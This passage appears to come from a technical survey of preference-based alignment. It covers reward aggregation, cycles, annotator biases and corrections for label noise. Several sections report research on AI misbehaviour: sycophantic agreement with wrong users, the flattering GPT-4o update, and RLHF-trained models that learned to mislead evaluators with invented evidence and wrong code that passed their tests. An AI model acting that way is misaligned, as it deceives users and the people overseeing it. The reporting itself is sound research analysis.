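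Gölz and colleagues consider the guarantee reasonable for realistic choosers. If a user would pick the worst possible response over the best in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34, so the policy provides at least 43% of the best achievable average value. But Nash learning can't recover information that the comparisons lack. In the example with A and B, at a sharpness of 50, it too chooses A, because A wins 60% of the time.

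The guarantee also covers only the average over all users and, according to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), does not extend to subgroups. The paper studies whether a policy that can see a user's settings and stored memories could meet the bound for many overlapping groups at once.

### Majorities that form a cycle

A preference model can also represent cycles, which no reward can fit. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that cycles can arise even when every person is consistent. Suppose people rank three responses as follows.

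| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if no pair is tied, a reward can agree with every majority only when there is no such cycle.

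In this example, the Borda counts are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always produces A, although 60% of people prefer C to A. The Nash policy produces A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%, and this mixture wins half the time against each response. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects a divided population better, and that it changes only slightly when the groups change slightly, while the response that maximizes the reward can switch completely.

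But Nash learning doesn't always protect minority preferences. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the Nash policy mixes responses only if no single response beats every other by a majority. So if 51% of people prefer response A to everything else, the policy always produces A.

It is unclear how often majorities form cycles over AI responses. Liu and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of them produced a cycle. They also prove that if people draw their rankings independently from certain random distributions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real people's tastes have much more structure. For instance, if everyone has a favourite length and likes a response less the further it is from that length, majorities can't form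 a cycle.

Direct evidence requires many people to judge all three pairs among the same three responses, and few preference datasets provide this. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found a cycle in a large electorate. Other results come from metrics or constructed data:

- In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), measures such as accuracy, speed and output length "voted" on language models, which produced cycles in 51 of 57 subjects of a knowledge test.
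- The researchers behind *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built cycles from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion from pair to pair, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

A single AI model's choices can also form cycles, as a population's can, perhaps for a similar reason. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a language model's repeated choices can combine several orderings, each consistent on its own.

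*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood. Concavity rules out inferior solutions where training might get stuck. The Bradley–Terry model has a concave log-likelihood when each item has its own score, but a neural reward model already lacks one, so losing concavity matters less for language models.

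### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a single model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution should be wide where hidden context matters. One version predicts the average and standard deviation of each response's score. It is much like the model for finding contested pairs in MultiPref, but it learns from plain choices and treats the two responses' scores as independent. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

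They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The models weren't given the criterion each annotator had used. They then used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful response, to measure how often the reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Training data | Score used for ranking | Harmful response ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
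|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Ordinary reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Ordinary reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Ordinary reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average, first version | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | 1st percentile, first version | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Average, second version | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | 1st percentile, second version | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by their average scores did worse on jailbreaks than using an ordinary reward. The improvement came from ranking them by the 1st percentile of their scores, which penalizes a response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another. The spread of scores also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the first version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data and 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data.

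Ranking by the lowest plausible score makes sense for safety, where one serious objection may be enough to reject a response. It makes less sense for matters of taste, where it would favour bland responses that nobody dislikes. The experiment tested only how reward models rank responses, without training a language model on the new scores.

### Rewards for groups and individuals

Developers can better separate differences between people from randomness in each person's choices if they know which comparisons came from the same person. Repeating questions also helps. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same annotator to estimate how much preferences vary between people, then use that estimate to correct the DPO loss. In a small simulation, the correction moved the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward.

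If users of every type label every pair, the average reward can be recovered exactly, given enough data. Suppose two equally common types have reward gaps of +3 and −1 between A and B, and one user of each type labels the pair. Both choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both choose B with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. The ratio of these probabilities is about 7.4, or e², where the exponent is the sum of the two gaps. Half the exponent is the average gap, 1, so the unanimous labels are enough to recover it.

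Shirali and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF conversations with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree. They prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and still yields the right answer must also discard those pairs. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but requires more resources.

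Anonymous data can sometimes reveal how groups of users differ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that if there are exactly two types of user, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, the exact win rates among five or more items almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group. The impossibility results concern a worst case that such simple populations usually avoid. The theorem is less useful for language models, because nobody knows the number of types and most responses appear in only one comparison.

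A developer who has a reward for each group still needs a way to combine them. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group. Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't determine who is worst off. Suppose one group's scores are 2 for A and 1 for B, and another's are 0 for A and 3 for B. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the method chooses B. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the lowest scores become 2 for A and 1 for B, so the method chooses A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums, including the average, avoid this problem.

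Averaging people's fitted rewards has a similar problem, because the rewards aren't on a common scale. A person's comparisons reveal only the product of the value gap between two options and the person's sharpness, meaning how consistently they choose the option they value more. A decisive person therefore gets larger fitted reward gaps than a hesitant person with the same values, and has more influence on the average.

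There are also practical objections to grouping people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, that preferences change with context, and that small groups provide little data. They warn that a model tailored to each individual could reinforce existing biases and create echo chambers.

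### Sets of rewards that match the split

Halpern and colleagues instead train a small set of rewards without identifying annotators or groups. The set is calibrated if, for every pair A and B, the weighted share of rewards that rank A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, for example, a reward with weight 0.6 could rank A higher and one with weight 0.4 could rank B higher. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, and that removing rewards with extreme rankings does limited damage to calibration.

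To build a set of rewards, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, and continue. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, whose "annotators" are AI models, two to four rewards achieved a lower error than any single reward could. This comparison counts only which response a single reward ranks higher, so its prediction for every pair is 0% or 100%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60–40 split from a score gap of 0.41, but it can't give the 40% a policy of their own.

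Rewards calibrated on pairs can still be wrong about how many people like each response best. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is the favourite of half. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that only richer questions, such as asking people to pick the best of several responses, could remove it.

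A developer can use the set by showing users several responses, letting them choose a policy, or picking a policy at random for each request. These methods have very different results in the example with A and B.

| What users receive | Average value |
|---|---|
| Always A | 0.36 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.50 |
| Always B | 0.70 |
| Each user's favourite | 0.76 |

Choosing responses at random to match the population's split does worse than always giving the better single response, because many users receive the response they value less. Letting each user choose does best, but it beats the better single response by only 0.06.

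### Keeping one reward

Developers sometimes have to use one policy for everyone because they can't tell which type of user is asking. Shirali and colleagues add that one policy may be preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues accept that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, may be better than reproducing the population's split in opinion.

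A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 also supports using a single reward equal to the sum of everyone's values, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify this target. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over uncertain outcomes, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. If society also treats people alike, and is indifferent between two options whenever everyone is, its preferences must follow the sum of individual values. However, the theorem doesn't support the reward that standard training produces, which follows the Borda count, and it doesn't provide a way to measure different people's values in the same units.

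Shirali and colleagues regard how to combine rewards as a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Keeping a pseudonymous identifier for each annotator takes little effort and lets a developer try different ways of combining rewards on the same data.

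## Errors that annotators share

If annotators all err in the same direction, knowing who made each comparison doesn't help correct the error, and collecting more comparisons only gives a more precise estimate of their mistaken judgment. More comparisons do correct errors that annotators make independently, which the next section covers.

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each response as

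quality + w × length,

where quality is what the annotator would value on a careful reading, and w is undeserved credit for extra words. A is better than B by 1 point, B is 300 words longer, and w is 0.5 per 100 words. B then leads by 0.5, and 62% of annotators choose it.

| Comparisons of this pair | Estimated lead for B (95% range) | True lead for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 | −1 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 to 0.63 | −1 |
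| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | −1 |

Taking a majority vote makes this error more frequent. When 62% of annotators choose B, the worse response, a majority vote among three annotators picks B 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it over 99% of the time. If 62% had chosen the better response instead, the majority would have been right at those same rates.

Researchers can't determine w from the choices alone. If longer responses are also better by 0.3 points per 100 words on average, the implied reward rises by 0.8 per 100 words, and the comparisons don't show how much of that increase reflects better responses. To measure a bias, researchers need other evidence, such as checked answers or pairs of responses that differ in only one respect.

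### Length, formatting and tone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, then used reinforcement learning to tune language models with 7 billion parameters towards higher reward scores. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes wins. RLCD has no human choices, because its creators prompted a model for both the better and the worse responses.

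| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left among responses of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's annotators only slightly favoured longer answers, but the scores of a reward model trained on their comparisons correlated strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models scored the two responses in most training pairs almost equally. Where the scores differed clearly, the longer response usually scored higher, even when annotators had preferred the shorter one. A network can detect length much more easily than accuracy, so a slight preference for length in the data can become a strong one in the reward.

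The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, AI judges used in place of people preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time.

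Arena's votes show a similar pattern. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry fit that ranks the chatbots. Each chatbot's adjusted score estimates its strength against an opponent with the same style. The coefficient for length was 0.249, eight times the largest coefficient for formatting. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that longer answers may also be better in ways the adjustment doesn't measure, for instance because they include reasoning.

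In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and emoji to the features its chatbot ranking adjusts for. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and almost zero for emoji. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this figure doesn't adjust for which chatbots wrote them, and the enthusiastic chatbots may have been better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time, since a slow response may lose votes regardless of its content.

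### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers used a regression to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses also had an advantage.

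The researchers also wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and compared responses that agreed persuasively with responses that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the persuasive agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the persuasive agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold these beliefs themselves, so their errors show how persuasive the responses were, not that people like to hear their own views repeated.

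However, users are often right, and a good response should then agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported it. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

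| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, people favoured responses that agreed with the user mostly where agreement was appropriate. In Arena, people also strongly favoured agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Annotators for Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries to study diverse values, showed almost no preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that annotators generally reward flattery. They add that a reward model could still learn to favour agreement from cases where the user's claim is valid and then apply that preference where the claim is invalid.

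More recent models remain sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 tests in which models from seven families agreed with simple statements of wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a user's profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

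Human comparisons may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judges' instructions emphasized values such as empathy than when the instructions played those values down.

### Confident and familiar text

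Annotators also miss errors in confident writing. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample carefully themselves. These are the shares of responses marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals:

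| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles by number of errors in exactly the wrong order. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, which had the most. Part of the real difference in errors probably comes from length, since cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers' labels weren't strictly unbiased either, but their bias seems unlikely to explain such large gaps.

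Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but they point out that good responses may simply seem more assertive. They also found that factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that annotators also systematically favour text that sounds typical, and that this "typicality bias" helps explain why trained models give less varied answers. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring*, the paper tested this on 6,874 response pairs from HelpSteer and found that people consistently preferred responses to which untuned language models assign a higher probability. Clear and correct writing is also more probable, so this is evidence of a bias only if the two responses in each pair are equally good.

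To see how this could reduce variety, suppose the implied reward is quality + α log π_ref, where π_ref is the response's probability under the starting model. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref^(1 + α/τ) × e^(quality/τ).

Suppose a model tells two equally good jokes, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α = 0.1, training raises the first joke's share to 69% if τ = 0.1 and to 92% if τ = 0.02.

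### Training on human approval

A bias in the data affects only the pairs that annotators see. Training can do more damage because it changes the responses. If w stays at 0.5 per 100 words while the difference in length grows from 100 words to 1,000, the undeserved credit grows from 0.5 to 5. (A later section covers how selection from many candidates magnifies a bias.)

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning,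 without telling the evaluators which was which.

For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Arena's votes. They had too few human judgements to train one for programming. Because their evaluators typically ran a few simple tests, the reward was instead whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
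|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two rows cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier problems don't explain the rise in approval. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

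The 41% in the first column reflects a weakness people already had before the model was trained, and the additional 24 points come from changes in the model's answers. The model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong choice, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests.

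Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize true correctness, and these gave more correct answers and wrong answers that misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The reward also has to contain the same errors as the evaluators' judgments. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators had only three minutes for a long passage, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models and more careful evaluators.

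### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, then changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the harm. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

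The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to responses in ChatGPT, along with other changes such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Because OpenAI released the changes together, its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

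Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

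The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users who liked being flattered would improve these results as well as the training reward. Testing more users would have made the results more precise but would not have removed the bias. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

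OpenAI still considered user feedback a useful signal, but promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

### Bias or taste

Some people may really want longer or warmer responses. The credit for length in the small model would then be part of quality, and correcting for it would make the reward worse. The comparisons would look the same whether annotators wanted these traits or favored them by mistake. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public comparison site, says the effect of style is difficult to separate from genuine preference.

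A shared tendency is most clearly a bias when the question has a right answer. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, so those who approved a wrong answer failed at a task they wanted to get right. Hosking and colleagues asked whether a response contained a factual error, which doesn't depend on whether the reader likes a confident tone. An Arena vote for the longer of two correct answers is much harder to call a mistake.

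Experiments that change one attribute can show what causes a choice. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests AI judges on pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, altering an irrelevant attribute while trying to keep quality the same. But someone still has to decide that the attribute is irrelevant. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly people and reward models respond to the same edits. If a reward model favours an attribute more than people do, human taste can't justify the excess.

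A more direct test would be to tell annotators about the suspected fault and ask them to choose again. An annotator who chose a long answer might change their mind on learning that its last three paragraphs repeat the first. If they still preferred it, the developer should probably treat the choice as a matter of taste.

The evidence suggests that annotators' preference for longer responses is only partly an error. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until responses became repetitive, as one would expect if readers valued the extra content. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. Neither finding justifies a reward that follows length as closely as the one trained on WebGPT.

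It is harder to judge whether a preference for warmth is an error. Someone who behaved badly in a quarrel may sincerely want comfort, and their vote for a supportive answer would then record their wish accurately, but the answer might also lead them to make a worse decision. Collecting more votes of the same kind won't settle whether to train on what people want at that moment or on what they would endorse later.

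### Corrections and their results

According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, biases towards length and formatting are easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. Even for length, simple remedies have had uneven results. Singhal and colleagues tried removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. They also tried adding pairs in which a response to the prompt was labelled better than a response to a different prompt. Each cell in the table gives the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, then the correlation of its scores with length.

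| Training pairs | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Some loss is expected when the test choices also favour length, but accuracy on WebGPT fell to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. On Stack, a language model trained with the balanced reward wrote much shorter answers, averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and AI judges preferred them to answers from the model trained with the original reward 57% of the time. On RLCD, the judges preferred the balanced model's answers only 44% of the time.

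Adding mismatched pairs reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy, but the resulting language models won 49%, 58% and 44% of their comparisons on the three datasets. Subtracting a length penalty during reinforcement learning often stopped the reward from rising at all.

A statistical adjustment is simpler when the aim is to compare finished models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a model to an AI judge's choices and predicts what the judge would prefer if both responses were equally long. This raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. However, Arena's voters also favour length, so the higher correlation shows that the adjusted test is closer to human votes, which may still contain a shared bias.

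To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues gave the Claude 2 reward model an altered conversation in which the user had asked for truthful answers. It then picked truthful responses somewhat more reliably, but a large gap remained. On the hardest misconceptions, picking the best of 4,096 responses with the unaltered reward model left about 75% of the answers sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have left about 25%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that responses agreeing with the user aren't preferred too often when the user needs correcting.

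*Verbalized Sampling* tries to restore lost variety by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, without changing the reward. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers when asked for probabilities and 93% when asked for a plain list.

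Better evaluation could keep some errors out of the data, but the aids tested so far were not enough. The students in the programming experiment could run their own tests, and they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but this was not enough either. More time seems to help, since the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

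Researchers have also proposed giving evaluators AI-written critiques, generated tests or debates between models. Wen and colleagues note that most studies haven't tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. They tried an automatic detector based on a model's internal activity. An earlier version had separated right from wrong programs almost perfectly in a model trained to write flawed code, but the detector did little better than guessing on their own models.

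## Training on wrong labels and correcting for them

When annotators make mistakes independently and at random, enough votes on a pair will reveal which response is better, but they will understate by how much. Suppose a careful annotator would choose A with probability p, and a slip reverses each choice with probability e, the flip rate. A's share of the recorded choices is then

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p.

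With a flip rate of 20%, a response that people truly prefer 88% of the time is labeled as preferred 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88, or 73%, of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap is then 1 instead of 2.

| True gap | True share for A | Recorded share, 20% flips | Implied gap, 20% flips | Implied gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
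| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| Infinite | 100% | 80% | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The better response still wins most of the recorded choices as long as the flip rate is below 50%. But flipping shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones, so the data no longer fit a Bradley–Terry reward exactly. For example, if A's reward is 2 higher than B's, B's is 2 higher than C's, and 20% of labels are flipped, then A beats B and B beats C in 73% of recorded choices, and A beats C in 79%. A Bradley–Terry reward that fit the first two shares would predict 88% for A over C.

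If annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores still rank the responses correctly, because flipped labels pull every response's average win rate towards 50% in the same proportion. If they compare only some of the pairs, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose they compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. A's true score is 4 points above C's, B's is 2 above D's, and D's is 1 above C's, so A is 1 point better than B. With 20% of labels flipped, the fit puts A 1.32 points above C but B 0.99 + 0.57 = 1.56 points above C, so B ranks first. Collecting more votes on the same three pairs would not correct this.

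### Flips that depend on content

Mistakes can also reverse the order of a single pair if they are more common in one direction. Suppose 73% of annotators would choose A on a careful reading, but B sounds more confident. People who would have chosen A pick B by mistake 40% of the time, while people who would have chosen B pick A by mistake only 5% of the time. A's recorded share is 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.05 × 0.27, or 45%, so B appears better. The overall flip rate is 31%, and a correction that assumes random flips at that rate would make B's apparent lead larger. (This is a shared bias of the kind described in the previous section.)

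In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that mistakes linked to a response's position are less harmful. If each response appears first half the time, flip rates of 10% for one position and 30% for the other have the same effect as 20% for both. They also give the example of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. Random ordering doesn't remove that bias, because it applies whichever response appears first. They acknowledge that their analysis assumes errors don't depend on content, and that real annotators are more likely to confuse similar responses.

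### Adding flips on purpose

Researchers usually measure the damage from wrong labels by reversing some labels themselves. In an early study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter language model on its choices. One set of simulated annotators flipped labels at random, another followed the Bradley–Terry formula with adjustable sharpness, and a third always chose the response they thought scored higher but misjudged the scores.

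All three kinds of error did similar harm at the same flip rate. At flip rates below 30%, a 10-point increase lowered the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50% it made the model worse.

The formula for the recorded share may explain why the loss gets steeper. At a flip rate of e, flips multiply a preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, so detecting the same preference takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. This is about 3 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

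Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, repeated the exercise with newer models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B, on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and on Reddit summaries. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared its pick with the language model's default response. Averaged over both models and datasets, the pick won 76.0% of the time with no added flips, 71.6% with 20% and 61.5% with 40%. In the worst case, Qwen on the helpfulness data with 40% flips, it won only 43.9%, so selection did more harm than good. (A later section covers errors in best-of-N selection more fully.)

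The original labels also contain errors, so the total error rate is higher than the share of labels reversed. If 24.5% of Anthropic's labels are already wrong, as the simple conversion from agreement suggested, reversing 40% of all labels at random leaves about 45% wrong.

### Corrections to the loss

Some corrections change only the training loss. Δ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, and ε is the flip rate the developer assumes. The last column shows the result when A's true share is 88%, flips have reduced it to 73%, and ε is set correctly to 0.2.

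| Method | Loss on one record | Needs a flip rate? | Fitted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log σ(Δ) | No | 73% |
| Label smoothing | −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) | Yes | 64% |
| Robust DPO | [ −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ) ] / (1 − 2ε) | Yes | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | −log[ (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ], with a = ε/(1 − ε) | Yes, or an upper limit | 88% |
| Sigmoid loss | σ(−Δ) | No | Towards 100% |

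Label smoothing treats every recorded choice as having a probability ε of being wrong. This keeps the estimated reward gap finite when a pair has only one vote, but it doesn't undo flipped labels. Flips already move the preferred response's share of the votes toward one half, and smoothing moves it closer still by mixing each label with its opposite. Conservative DPO is DPO with label smoothing.

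Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, instead subtracts a weighted loss for the opposite label. If 20% of labels are reversed (ε = 0.2), the loss for the recorded order gets a weight of 1.33 and the loss for the opposite order gets −0.33. When averaged over correct and reversed records, the terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving the loss that clean labels would have given.

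That holds for the average, but most pairs have only one vote. On a single vote, the robust loss falls without limit as the gap grows, so a flexible network can fit a reversed label with great confidence. The result is also sensitive to ε. If the true flip rate is 10%, an 88% preference is recorded as 80%. Correcting for a 20% rate instead would raise this to slightly over 100%, which no finite gap can match.

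In Wang and colleagues' loss, the predicted probability of each record includes the chance ε that its label was flipped, so a record that strongly contradicts the model has little influence. At Δ = −4 and ε = 0.2, its push on the gap is 0.05, compared with 0.98 in ordinary training. They also prove that if the better response would always win without flips, setting ε too high does no harm, so a developer needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. When true preferences are less than certain, setting ε too high exaggerates the gaps but keeps their order.

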